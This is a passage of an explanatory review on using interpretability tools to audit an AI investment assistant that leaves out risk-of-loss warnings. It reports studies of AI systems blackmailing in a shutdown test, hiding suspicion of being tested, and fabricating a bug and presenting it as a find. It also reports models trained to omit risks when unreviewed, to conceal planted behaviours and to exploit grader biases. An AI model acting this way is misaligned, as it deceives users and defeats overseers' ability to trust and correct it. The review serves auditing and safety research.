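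The active topics depend on the question as well as the text. The researchers gave Gemma a news article about a bank that had lost a client for its fund services and was cutting jobs. Features for passive investing stood out when the question was about the S&P 500, and features for human resources stood out when it was about employment. To estimate how much each feature contributed to a forecast, the researchers multiplied its activation by the forecast's sensitivity to it. They also asked Gemma which topics mattered. Its answers correlated significantly with the estimates for 10 of the 14 quantities it forecast, so they were only a rough guide to which topics contributed.

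A scan of the prompt about the note would probably show the topics derivatives, fixed income and equity markets, and it would show the same topics for a note that protects principal. Loss of principal isn't one of the 46 topics, so even if some feature responded only to unprotected principal, the method would label it with whichever topic fitted best.

### Dispositions

Chen and colleagues also changed a disposition, risk aversion. They prompted Gemma to choose between US Treasuries and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. To make it more risk-averse, they either instructed it to be "10%" or "20%" more risk-averse or used steering, which adds a direction to the state, here a multiple of one feature's column in $W_d$. Both methods made Treasuries more likely, but the probability changed smoothly with steering and jumped with instructions. The instruction also changed other topics, the largest by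 about half as much as risk aversion.

They then asked Gemma to choose between two equally risky projects with net present values of $12 million and $7 million, a choice that shouldn't depend on risk aversion. Gemma switched to the $7 million project when strongly instructed to be risk-averse, but never did under steering, at any strength they tried. This is better evidence for steering than the comparison of side effects, whose result partly follows from how the two methods work. Adding one feature's direction mostly changes that feature at the layer where it is added, whereas an instruction changes the states from the first layer on. Neuronpedia labels the steered feature "avoidance and caution in various contexts", so it isn't specific to money.

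Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, shifted a model's tendency to buy or sell by changing a "single neuron" in a feed-forward block. The block expands the state into a wider inner vector, then multiplies that vector by a matrix to project it back. The researchers added a constant $\Delta$ to one coordinate of the inner vector at every token position, which adds $\Delta$ times a fixed column of the matrix to the block's output. Changing the neuron therefore amounts to adding a steering direction that the model's weights already contain.

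To measure the tendency, they gave five open models equal amounts of matched good and bad evidence about each of 427 stocks and made them answer "buy" or "sell". The bias score is

$$\pi = \frac{N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}}{N_{\text{buy}} + N_{\text{sell}}},$$

which is 1 for a model that always buys and −1 for one that always sells. They then looked for the $\Delta$ that would bring each model to 0.

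| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.575 | −0.010 | 29.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.623 | −0.026 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.095 | 0.010 | 21.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Mistral-24B | −0.029 | −0.029 | 0% |

A score of 0.575 means Qwen chose "buy" about 79% of the time on balanced evidence. Gemma and Mistral were already neutral and needed no change, but other values of $\Delta$ moved their scores too. In all five models the score moved steadily in one direction as $\Delta$ increased, and in four it covered nearly the whole range.

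The intervention did little damage to the model's other abilities. On seven benchmarks, including general knowledge, mathematics and financial calculations, no score changed by more than 1.60 percentage points, and no drop was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. These checks used settings meant to produce bias scores of −0.3, 0 and 0.3, so they don't cover the strongest shifts.

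The bias also affected what the model looked for. Park and colleagues had Qwen research 417 companies by searching their earnings calls, then write a memo. Moving Qwen from its usual optimism to neutral raised the emphasis on downside risks by 88% in its searches, 41% in the passages it opened and 74% in its memos. A bank's assistant with a strong tendency to buy might therefore leave out the risk to principal because it never opened the page that describes that risk, in which case there would be no hidden claim to find inside the model.

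The coordinate was chosen because it gave the best control, but three others in Qwen also covered the full range from always selling to always buying, so these results don't show that a model keeps its investment stance in one place. The shift changed Qwen's verdicts on both JPMorgan Chase and NVIDIA from "buy" to "sell" on unchanged evidence, so it isn't specific to one company.

Whether a direction changes a model's choices depends heavily on how researchers obtain it. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B choose between two gambles 3,000 times, each time keeping the chosen gamble and replacing the other. They inferred the model's preferences from the gambles it chose, then used regression to find the direction in its internal states that best predicted them. Adding this direction made the model more willing to take risks in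 four standard choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000, and subtracting it made the model less willing. A direction obtained by comparing words about risk with words about safety had little effect.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured risk-taking with a card-turning game and a balloon-pumping game, and gave the models two questionnaires. They counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random directions produced. Directions derived from the models' own choices changed their play in all 16 combinations of method, model and game. Directions derived from descriptions of people, such as thrill-seekers, changed play in none of 40 combinations, but changed the questionnaire answers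 in 31 of 40.

Adding one direction of each type with opposite signs made a model report more risk-taking while it took less, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. An assistant that describes itself as cautious may therefore not give cautious advice. The directions that changed how a model played kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so a direction from either game might not change advice about a note.

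Chen and colleagues' feature seems to be an exception, because they found it using texts about risk aversion and it changed a choice. But their prompt described one option as "higher risk" and the other as "low risk", so a feature for avoidance could have acted on those words.

### Paper losses and realized losses

An investor has a *paper* loss while still holding an asset that has fallen in value and a *realized* loss after selling it. In experiments, people have taken more risk after paper losses and less after realized ones. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether a model's states show this difference and whether it affects the model's risk-taking. The states do show it, but changing them along the corresponding direction didn't reliably change the model's choices.

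The study used Gemma 3 4B and 756 matched pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt described an outcome as still open and the other described it as settled. The average layer-18 state for settled outcomes minus the average for open ones gave a direction. In 91.1% of 756 new pairs, the settled prompt's state lay further along this direction than the open prompt's. The same was true of 92.9% of 28 pairs that a different model had written, and 80.6% of 324 pairs that asked for a bet or an investment choice.

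The second question was tested by steering the model on 648 prompts that asked how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Pushing the state toward "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength of the push. Pushing it toward "open" also raised the average, by 12 francs. The median change was zero in every case. If this direction controlled risk-taking, reversing it should have had the opposite effect.

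This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there is little sign that the intervention worked. When the researchers asked the model directly whether an outcome was paper or realized, the share of "realized" answers rose only from 14.0% without steering to 19.8% with it. (This check used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts repeated the instructions.) They changed only the last position at one layer, so the description of the outcome was still available at earlier positions. Kocielnik and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that a direction obtained from descriptions rarely affects choices. The direction may also capture a general contrast between open and closed matters, since the prompts included reimbursements and academic results.

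This study comes closer to examining a claim about a product than the work on topics and dispositions does, because whether a loss is realized is a fact about one investment. But its prompts stated that fact, while the model has to infer the risk from the prompt about the note.

### Claims about particular companies

In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) recovered facts that weren't in their prompts. They gave Llama-3-8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and trained a linear model to predict the true figure from the last token's state. They did this with statistics for over 3,000 US counties and with figures such as total assets for 1,986 listed US companies. The linear model was about as accurate as Llama's written answers for common statistics like population, and usually more accurate for obscure ones.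 On average, its rank correlation with the true figures was about 0.16 higher than that of the written answers.

For most of the company figures, a prompt with only the company's name worked as well as one that also named the figure. The state may therefore hold general information about the company, such as its size and industry, which the linear model learns to convert into an estimate of total assets. Similarly, a probe could estimate how risky a bank's notes usually are even if the state represents nothing about the particular note.

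Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, come closest to the case of the note, closer than Tatsat and Shater's lens readings of GPT-2. For each of 12 US companies, they wrote a paragraph about a specific risk, such as how near the company was to breaching a loan condition, and put it into a condensed annual report. Control versions had one of five neutral paragraphs of the same length in its place. The model then had to pick a code for "buy", "hold" or "sell", and the paragraph's influence was

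$$p(\text{sell} \mid \text{risk}) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} p(\text{sell} \mid \text{neutral}_m).$$

Liu and Liu repeated the test with more and more unrelated text around the report. For the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the influence was 3.2 percentage points at 2,000 tokens, 0.5 at 8,000, 0.1 at 32,000 and 0.4 at 128,000. The last two were no larger than the effect of an irrelevant paragraph. Yet when they asked directly about the risk, the model gave the correct facts for all 12 companies at every length. Even an effect of 3.2 points could easily leave the top-ranked recommendation unchanged.

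Liu and Liu then read the states with the J-lens and a sparse autoencoder. At the risk paragraph, words for the risk ranked about equally high at all lengths, and risk features were 30 to 60 times as active as in neutral paragraphs. At the last position before the recommendation, neither method found anything specific to the risk, even at 2,000 tokens, where the paragraph did affect the answer. The state at that position must have differed, because the probabilities are computed from it and they changed, but neither method detected the difference. An auditor who read only the state behind "receive" could miss a risk to principal for the same reason.

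Some layers of Qwen3.5 keep a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at earlier positions. Liu and Liu used this to test how information about the risk reached the answer. They gave the model the risk paragraph but replaced its running summary with one from a neutral version, which removed 65% of the paragraph's influence. In a separate test, blocking attention to the paragraph removed 44% to 48%, so both routes carried the information. Removing the risk features' directions from the paragraph's states at one layer had no more effect than removing random directions, so there is no evidence that the model used the content the tools could read.

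These readings still don't isolate a claim, because the risk paragraphs and the neutral ones were about different things, and words such as "default" could reflect the topic. Better evidence comes from seven versions of each risk, ranging from nearly harmless to nearly ruinous. At 2,000 tokens, the average probability of "sell" rose by 23 percentage points from the mildest version to the most severe, which suggests that the model used the paragraph's details and not only its subject. However, that evidence comes from the model's output, which was a single code rather than a reply in which it could have mentioned the risk.

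### An experiment with the note

To find a claim about a particular product, researchers would have to vary the product's terms, keep the wording matched, and compare the states with complete replies. They could start with 60 invented notes, each with three sets of terms, and tell the model that the index falls by either 5% or 50% by maturity. Leaving out interest and assuming the issuer pays what it owes, an investor who put in $1,000 gets back:

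| Terms | Index falls 5% | Index falls 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Principal fully protected | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Investor bears losses beyond the first 10% | $1,000 | $600 |
| No protection | $950 | $500 |

In the table, the claim "This note can lose principal" is true of the notes with a 10% buffer and those with no protection, however far the index falls. For the buffered note, the claim "This investor loses principal" is false after a 5% fall and true after a 50% fall, although the terms are identical.

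A reading that reflects only the topic should barely differ across the table. If it reflects the wording of the terms, it will differ between notes but not between the two falls. If it reflects the size of the fall, it will change for the protected note as well. Only a reading of the investor's actual loss should change between the two falls for the buffered note and stay the same for the other two. The test set should include other numbers, such as a 20% buffer with falls of 15% and 25%, so that a probe can't succeed by memorizing the pairing of "buffer" and "50%". To test whether the model represents that a note can lose principal at all, the researchers could use the matched sentences in which "principal" and "interest" are swapped.

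Each prompt would end in "the investor will", and the researchers would keep only the notes for which "receive" ranks first in all six cases. They should compare the full next-token probabilities before examining the model's internal activations. They would then apply a lens, a probe and a verbalizer at the last position and at the notes' terms, where Liu and Liu found the clearest signal. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the issuer's name, would show how much the readings vary when nothing relevant changes.

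Patching would then test whether the model uses the information found with the tools. Copying states from the 50% prompt into the 5% prompt should change the model's answer to a loss for the buffered note but not for the protected one. The protected note is a useful control because changing the same number in its prompt doesn't change what the investor gets back.

Finally, the researchers would sample 59 complete replies to each of the 360 prompts, or 21,240 in total. If a warning had a 5% chance of appearing in each reply, it would probably appear at least once in 59. Someone who doesn't know which terms the model saw would sort the replies by whether they state the loss, leave it out or deny it. The researchers would do the same for a question that doesn't mention losses, such as whether the note suits a cautious saver.

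Suppose the readings follow the table, patching changes the answers about repayment, and the replies to the cautious saver still leave out the risk. The researchers would then have found that the model represents a claim about a particular product and can use it, but doesn't express it when it matters.

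## Auditing large instruction-tuned models

A bank can tell that its assistant's reply left out a warning by comparing the reply with the note's terms, without examining the model's internal states. If the terms put the principal at risk and the reply doesn't mention it, the reply is inadequate, whatever the model represented. Reading the internal states can help explain the omission, and different causes need different repairs. The model may never have worked out that the note can lose principal, or it may have worked that out and still written only about the 9%.

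| Reading finds the claim | Reply states it | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model understood the terms and passed the risk on | Keep the prompt as a test case for the reading method |
| Yes | No | Instructions or training steer replies away from losses, or the question didn't call for a warning | Change the instructions or the training reward (more product documents won't help) |
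| No | Yes | The warning is a stock phrase, the model worked out the risk while writing, or the reading missed the claim | Check that the warning disappears for a protected note |
| No | No | The model never saw the terms or drew no conclusion from them, or the reading missed the claim | Put the terms in the prompt, or have the model calculate the repayment before it answers |

Both kinds of omission are equally bad for the customer, and a bank could address both by attaching a fixed warning to every reply about an unprotected note. The warning wouldn't supply other information that the same training makes the assistant leave out, such as fees.

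Asking the assistant "Can this note lose principal?" also takes much less work than reading its internal states. If it wrongly answers no, the obvious next step is to give it better product information. If it answers yes, it can work out the risk when asked, but it may not have done so while writing the earlier reply. Reading its internal states from that reply could show whether it did.

### Models with planted behaviors

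To test auditing tools, testers need models whose hidden behavior they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models (14 behaviors × 2 × 2 training methods) from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model to have one behavior, such as flattering every user or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, using either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a more effective method.

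An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0%, also without using internal states. It had another model write many fragments of raw text for the audited model to continue outside the chat format.

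Five tools used internal states: the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. On models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more effective training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

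Sheshadri and colleagues trace part of this to how the agent used its tools. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. Another model wrote programs that only reproduced the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features for competitive programming in that model's states, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

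Two of the behaviors resemble a missing warning. One set of models withheld information from users who might harm animals, and the agent found this in 60 of 64 runs by chatting with them. Another set gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, much as a bank's assistant might leave out risks for certain customers. Chatting rarely exposed this behavior, and none of the tools that used internal states helped. When the agent had the model write the *user's* messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed that up.

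These results suggest that a bank should try many varied prompts before it reads any of the model's internal states. They don't transfer directly to the note, because an auditor who already knows that a warning is missing and which claim to look for has a much easier job than an agent searching for an unknown behavior. The success rates also don't show how often an agent using these tools would accuse a harmless model, since all 56 models had a behavior to find.

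If the auditor has both the fine-tuned model and the original, comparing them can show what the fine-tuning was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer states at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right].$$

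The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so a consistent topic in $\bar\delta_j$ must come from the fine-tuning. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens decoded from the difference included "stocks", "options" and "investments". With the difference added to its states, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about tripling the risk and high-growth stocks. From such results, an agent built on GPT-5 correctly concluded that the fine-tuning had promoted risky, high-return strategies. Across 33 fine-tuned models, agents given these results were more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

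In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave activation differences to a verbalizer, which named the concealed word for most of their taboo models.

Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting, because all the fine-tuning texts share a topic. When they mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the traces mostly disappeared. A bank that trains its assistant on a broad range of conversations may therefore leave few traces. Even a clear trace would show only a general push toward risky products, not a claim about a particular note.

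The planted behavior closest to the note comes from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B to leave out obvious risks only when the system prompt said that nobody reviews its replies. In one example, a user who hasn't exercised for 12 years has entered a marathon next month and asks where to stay the night before. The model recommends a hotel near the start and wishes the user luck. Under other system prompts, it warns about injury and heart problems, and a control model always warns the user.

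Ten prompting attacks, with 100 replies to each, failed to distinguish the two models. Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned both on 450 blatant examples of omitted risks, changing a random 5% of the trainable parameters. The model that already had the behavior began omitting risks everywhere sooner than the control. The fraction matters because with too few parameters neither model learns the behavior, and with too many both learn it easily.

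Each run's score was the behavior's strength after limited fine-tuning divided by its strength when every trainable parameter could change. On Qwen3.6-35B, an openly released model, the score was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, a behavior that other researchers had already found prompts to trigger. The score was 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which their search had found.

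A bank could use this method to test whether a model habitually omits losses, provided it can write examples of the omission. But the method doesn't read internal states, and Kane and colleagues haven't established its error rates. Their risk-omitting model would be a good one in which to read internal states, since it evidently can recognize the danger. Bazzani and Mossing trained their verbalizers on the same base model, so someone could check whether the verbalizers' descriptions mention injury equally often when the model warns and when it doesn't.

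### Audits of Claude models

Nobody knows in advance which claims a model that people use represents, so the value of a reading of its internals depends on how well other evidence supports it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has the nearest published parallel to a silent risk assessment. A user says they took Tylenol and the pain is gone. In one version the dose is 1,000 mg, which is normal, and in the other it is 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. Partway through the user's message, the J-lens listed "safely" and "safe" for the normal dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. The two prompts differ only in the number, so the topic can't explain the difference. At the same position, the base model's list had "pain" and "feels" for both doses. An auditor could run the same comparison on a note with a 10% buffer by changing the fall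 in the index from 5% to 50%.

In the same paper, Anthropic's researchers tested whether what the J-lens showed affected the model's behavior. In a safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As the model read his emails, the J-lens listed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for 28 words about artificial scenarios. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the removal and in 13 after it. Recognizing the test had therefore contributed to the good behavior, although the model still refused to blackmail the executive in the large majority of runs.

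Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They took transcripts from 16 evaluations and used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the model's activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. In 10 of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion.

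Since nobody can observe what the model suspects, they checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was low on real coding sessions, where only 2 of 50 transcripts counted as aware. It rose when they steered the model toward awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations whose prompts they rewrote to look more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track suspicion, but the percentages don't measure how strong the suspicion is. A rate of 20%, for example, doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

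The best confirmation came from training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and before the message had given any plausible clue, as if the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples. If a bank's assistant represents losses but leaves them out of its answers, the bank could look for a similar cause, such as training examples that pair questions about unprotected notes with answers written for protected ones.

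Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs helped find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

### Representing a loss and meaning to hide it

An assistant that represents a loss but doesn't mention it isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case that at first looks like deception. A user asked Opus 4.6 to compute a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

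The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model detected the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graph showed that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and relied more on that answer than on the tool's.

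The J-lens gave a similar warning sign in a similar scenario. It listed "hiding" before the tool had returned the wrong value, when there was nothing yet to hide. Anthropic's J-lens paper attributes the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. If a bank instructs an assistant to keep internal product ratings confidential, "hiding" could likewise appear beside a note for reasons unrelated to the principal.

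Another audit of Opus 4.6 found much stronger evidence of deception. The model failed to find a bug in some code, so it planted one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the J-lens lists when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word suggesting deception. The transcript alone shows the fabrication. A missing warning is weaker evidence because a model can omit one for many innocent reasons, including an instruction to be brief.

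To show intent, an auditor would need evidence that the model represented the customer as likely to be misled, and that this representation affected what it wrote. An assistant that warns about losses only when the prompt says a reviewer will read the reply deserves more suspicion than one that never warns about them. This pattern isn't conclusive, though, because Kane and colleagues trained it into their models, which may have learned only that certain phrases in the system prompt go with certain answers.

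Readings may also be poor at explaining why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error. They then asked a judge to determine whether the mark was the cause from the NLA's description of the original state. The judge's score improved early in the NLA's training and then plateaued, whatever changes the researchers made to the method. They suggest that states may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. An auditor who suspects that an instruction to sound positive caused an omission should therefore delete the instruction and sample again.

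### When a reading finds nothing

An auditor can also apply a lens or a verbalizer to an assistant's states and find no sign of "loss". This can happen for several reasons even when the model represents the loss.

The auditor may have chosen the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model often mentioned this knowledge. An NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through never did, though it mentioned individual biases, such as one favoring chocolate in recipes.

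What the NLA detects also depends on which tokens are sampled. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than Opus 4.6 expressed it in writing. The 50 sampled tokens usually didn't include the short passage where the model stated its suspicion, and even the descriptions of neighboring tokens didn't mention it.

A method may reveal hidden content only on some prompts, or miss content that another method finds. In a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, the J-lens lists included "fake" and "secretly" when the model began an ordinary coding answer, but no such words on other subjects. In another model with a hidden aim, the J-lens found "reward" and "bias", while the logit lens found neither at the same positions. Anthropic's J-lens paper also warns that a well-practiced bad habit might operate without the content the lens can read. For example, an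 assistant that has left out losses in thousands of training examples might do so automatically.

A verbalizer can also lose information that the state contains. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* measured this on Pythia-160M, a very small model trained to make its states easier to describe. The verbalizer's descriptions included only 29% of the relevant words from the text, and 44% to 63% of the words they included were right. When a probe on the same states found the same share of relevant words, about 80% of the words it picked were right.

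The weight of a clean reading therefore depends on how often the method finds a claim that is there. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the assistant does or doesn't represent the loss. A verbalizer mentions the loss 20% of the time if the model represents it and 3% of the time if it doesn't, roughly the rates that Torrielli and colleagues found for concealed words. After one description without any mention of loss, the probability that the model represents it is

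$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.97} \approx 0.45.$$

The reading lowered the probability only from 50% to 45%. A method that finds the claim 90% of the time and gives false alarms 5% of the time would have lowered it to about 10%.

### Access, cost and transfer

Anyone who wants to read a model's internal states needs its weights or the developer's help. A bank that rents a closed model usually receives only text and perhaps some token probabilities, so it can compare replies with product terms but can't run a lens. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an interface, and Kane and colleagues suggest that their method could work through such an interface.

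Open weights bring the problem of scale. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at six places in each of the 80 layers plus two others. A full matrix for each place would have needed about 32 billion numbers in total, nearly half as many as the model itself has. They instead wrote each matrix as the identity plus a product of two thin matrices. For states of width $d$ and thin matrices of rank $r$, a lens then has

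$$2dr + d = 2 \times 8{,}192 \times 64 + 8{,}192 \approx 1.06 \text{ million}$$

learned numbers, or about 509 million for all 482.

Lens training on a Llama model with 405 billion parameters ran for only eight steps, on 96 GPUs. This shows that the training can run at that size, but eight steps are too few to judge the quality of the lenses. The finished lenses for the 70-billion-parameter model had mixed results. They detected malicious instructions hidden in prompts almost perfectly on five tasks, but on a set of science questions their AUC was only 0.67, compared with 0.56 for the logit lens. They also share the tuned lens's bias toward the model's output.

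NLAs require much more compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, not counting the first stage. Each description is about 500 tokens, so describing every token of 10,000 replies with 300 tokens each would require generating about 1.5 billion tokens. Describing only ten positions per reply would reduce this to about 50 million.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the number of descriptions further by averaging the states of neighboring tokens and describing the average. For Qwen's made-up tool results, averaging helped until the window became longer than the made-up passage, because nearly every token in the passage carried the signal. For the taboo models, recovery of the secret word was strongest at the start of the reply, and wider windows steadily reduced it. Nobody knows which pattern a represented loss would follow.

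Probes need far less computation, because each one only computes a weighted sum. Developers have begun to prepare them for products, and Pettyjohn and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on building production-ready probes for Gemini, Google's family of models. A bank could run a probe on every reply and use the slower methods only on the replies the probe flags.

Newer models have replaced almost every model in these studies, including Llama 3.3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. A bank that installs an assistant today would therefore have to show that a method also works on its own model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but that they didn't study this carefully. Transfer matters because, as Torrielli and colleagues point out, training a new verbalizer for each fine-tuned copy would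 cost more than the audit.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes reusing one library of features across unrelated models. Wu and Che train a single sparse autoencoder on the states of four models and label its features. To audit a fifth model, they run all five on the same text and fit a linear map from the shared features to the new model's states. They then train a separate autoencoder on the part of those states that the map doesn't predict. They tested this by planting three odd aims, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, in both Mistral and Qwen. The planted aim ranked first in the separate autoencoder's results in all six cases.

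The shared features explained only 41% of the variation in Mistral's states and 27% in Qwen's. They also come from the other four models, so if a feature for "loss of principal" is active on the note's prompt, those models represent the loss, but the audited model may not. Wu and Che therefore require further evidence, such as an intervention, before counting an active feature as evidence about the audited model. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

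### Why most flags can be false

Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 replies about unprotected notes. In 100 of them, it represents the risk to principal but leaves out the warning. A detector finds 90% of these cases and also gives a false alarm on 5% of the other 9,900 replies. It therefore flags 90 real cases and 495 false ones, and the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} = \frac{90}{585} \approx 15\%.$$

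An auditor who reported 585 suppressed warnings would be wrong about 495 of them, even though the detector sounds accurate.

Reading the replies first makes the detector's flags much more reliable. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 replies contain no warning, including the 100 real cases. If the detector runs only on these 400, it flags 90 real cases and 15 false ones, so 86% of its flags are real. This assumes that the false-alarm rate is still 5% among the other 300 replies. It could be higher if some of them lack a warning because their prompts were unusual.

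A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has the same error rates, and the auditor keeps only replies that both detectors flag. If their errors are independent, about 81 real cases and 25 false ones remain out of the 10,000, so 77% of the remaining flags are correct. But if both detectors respond to financial vocabulary, the second could repeat all 495 false alarms, and the share of correct flags would stay at around 14%.

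The auditor also has to estimate the false-alarm rate. If a detector wrongly flags 10 of 200 protected notes, its measured rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%. Across all 10,000 replies, the share of flags that are correct could therefore be from about 9% to 25%.

Checking many positions in each reply makes false alarms more common. If each description has a 1% chance of mentioning a loss by mistake, and the errors are independent, 50 descriptions will include at least one mistaken mention 39% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept false alarms low by grading descriptions strictly. The two ordinary coding sessions they flagged were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had detected the topic of testing. A detector for losses would have the same trouble with a customer writing an essay about structured notes.

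### A protocol for an investment assistant

Suppose a bank has built an assistant on an open model, and a reviewer finds several replies that recommend unprotected notes without mentioning the risk of loss. An audit could go as follows.

1. *Define the claim and the test.* The claim could be "a fall in the index can reduce the principal repaid at maturity, even if the issuer pays everything it owes". Before reading any states, the auditor writes down which questions call for a warning, what wording counts as one, and which layers, positions and scores will count as finding the claim. Otherwise it is too easy to search until "loss" turns up somewhere.

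2. *Sample complete replies.* The auditor uses real customer questions with the bank's own system prompt, documents and sampling settings, and collects several replies to each. Someone who hasn't seen the readings sorts them by whether they state the loss, leave it out or deny it. The auditor also records whether the assistant opened the page with the terms. If it never did, that may explain the omission without any internal reading.

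3. *Read the states in two ways.* A probe trained on matched notes and a J-lens are a sensible pair, because one depends on labeled examples and the other doesn't. A verbalizer can suggest further explanations. It is safer to have it choose between "can lose principal" and "cannot lose principal" than to ask only about losses. Denamganaï describes a tool called StateWitness that works like this, scoring a question about deception by the margin between two fixed answers. The auditor should read replies with warnings as well as those without, or there will be nothing to compare.

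4. *Run controls.* Each note needs a protected twin with closely matched wording. A judge who sees only the prompt should also guess whether the note can lose principal. A copy of the assistant fine-tuned on an invented product, like the Alder Note, would show how often the methods miss a claim.

5. *Intervene.* The auditor patches in states from the protected twin, with a second unprotected note as the control, and checks whether statements about repayment change. A separate set of runs changes the prompt, for example by removing an instruction to sound positive or by stating that a compliance officer will read the reply. The patching tests whether the assistant uses the represented claim, and the new prompts test what makes it leave the claim out.

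6. *Report the uncertainty.* The report gives the model version, the layers and positions, every method tried and the error rates from the controls. Suppose both methods found the claim in 38 of 52 replies without a warning. That is 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 83%, before any allowance for the methods' own errors. The auditor could then write that the assistant "probably represented the risk in most of the replies that left it out". Saying that it "concealed" the risk would need the evidence about intent as well.

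The bank would have to repeat at least the controls after each model update, because a probe or lens fitted to the old version may give wrong results on the new one. The bank can still check every version's replies against the product terms, because that check needs no refitting.
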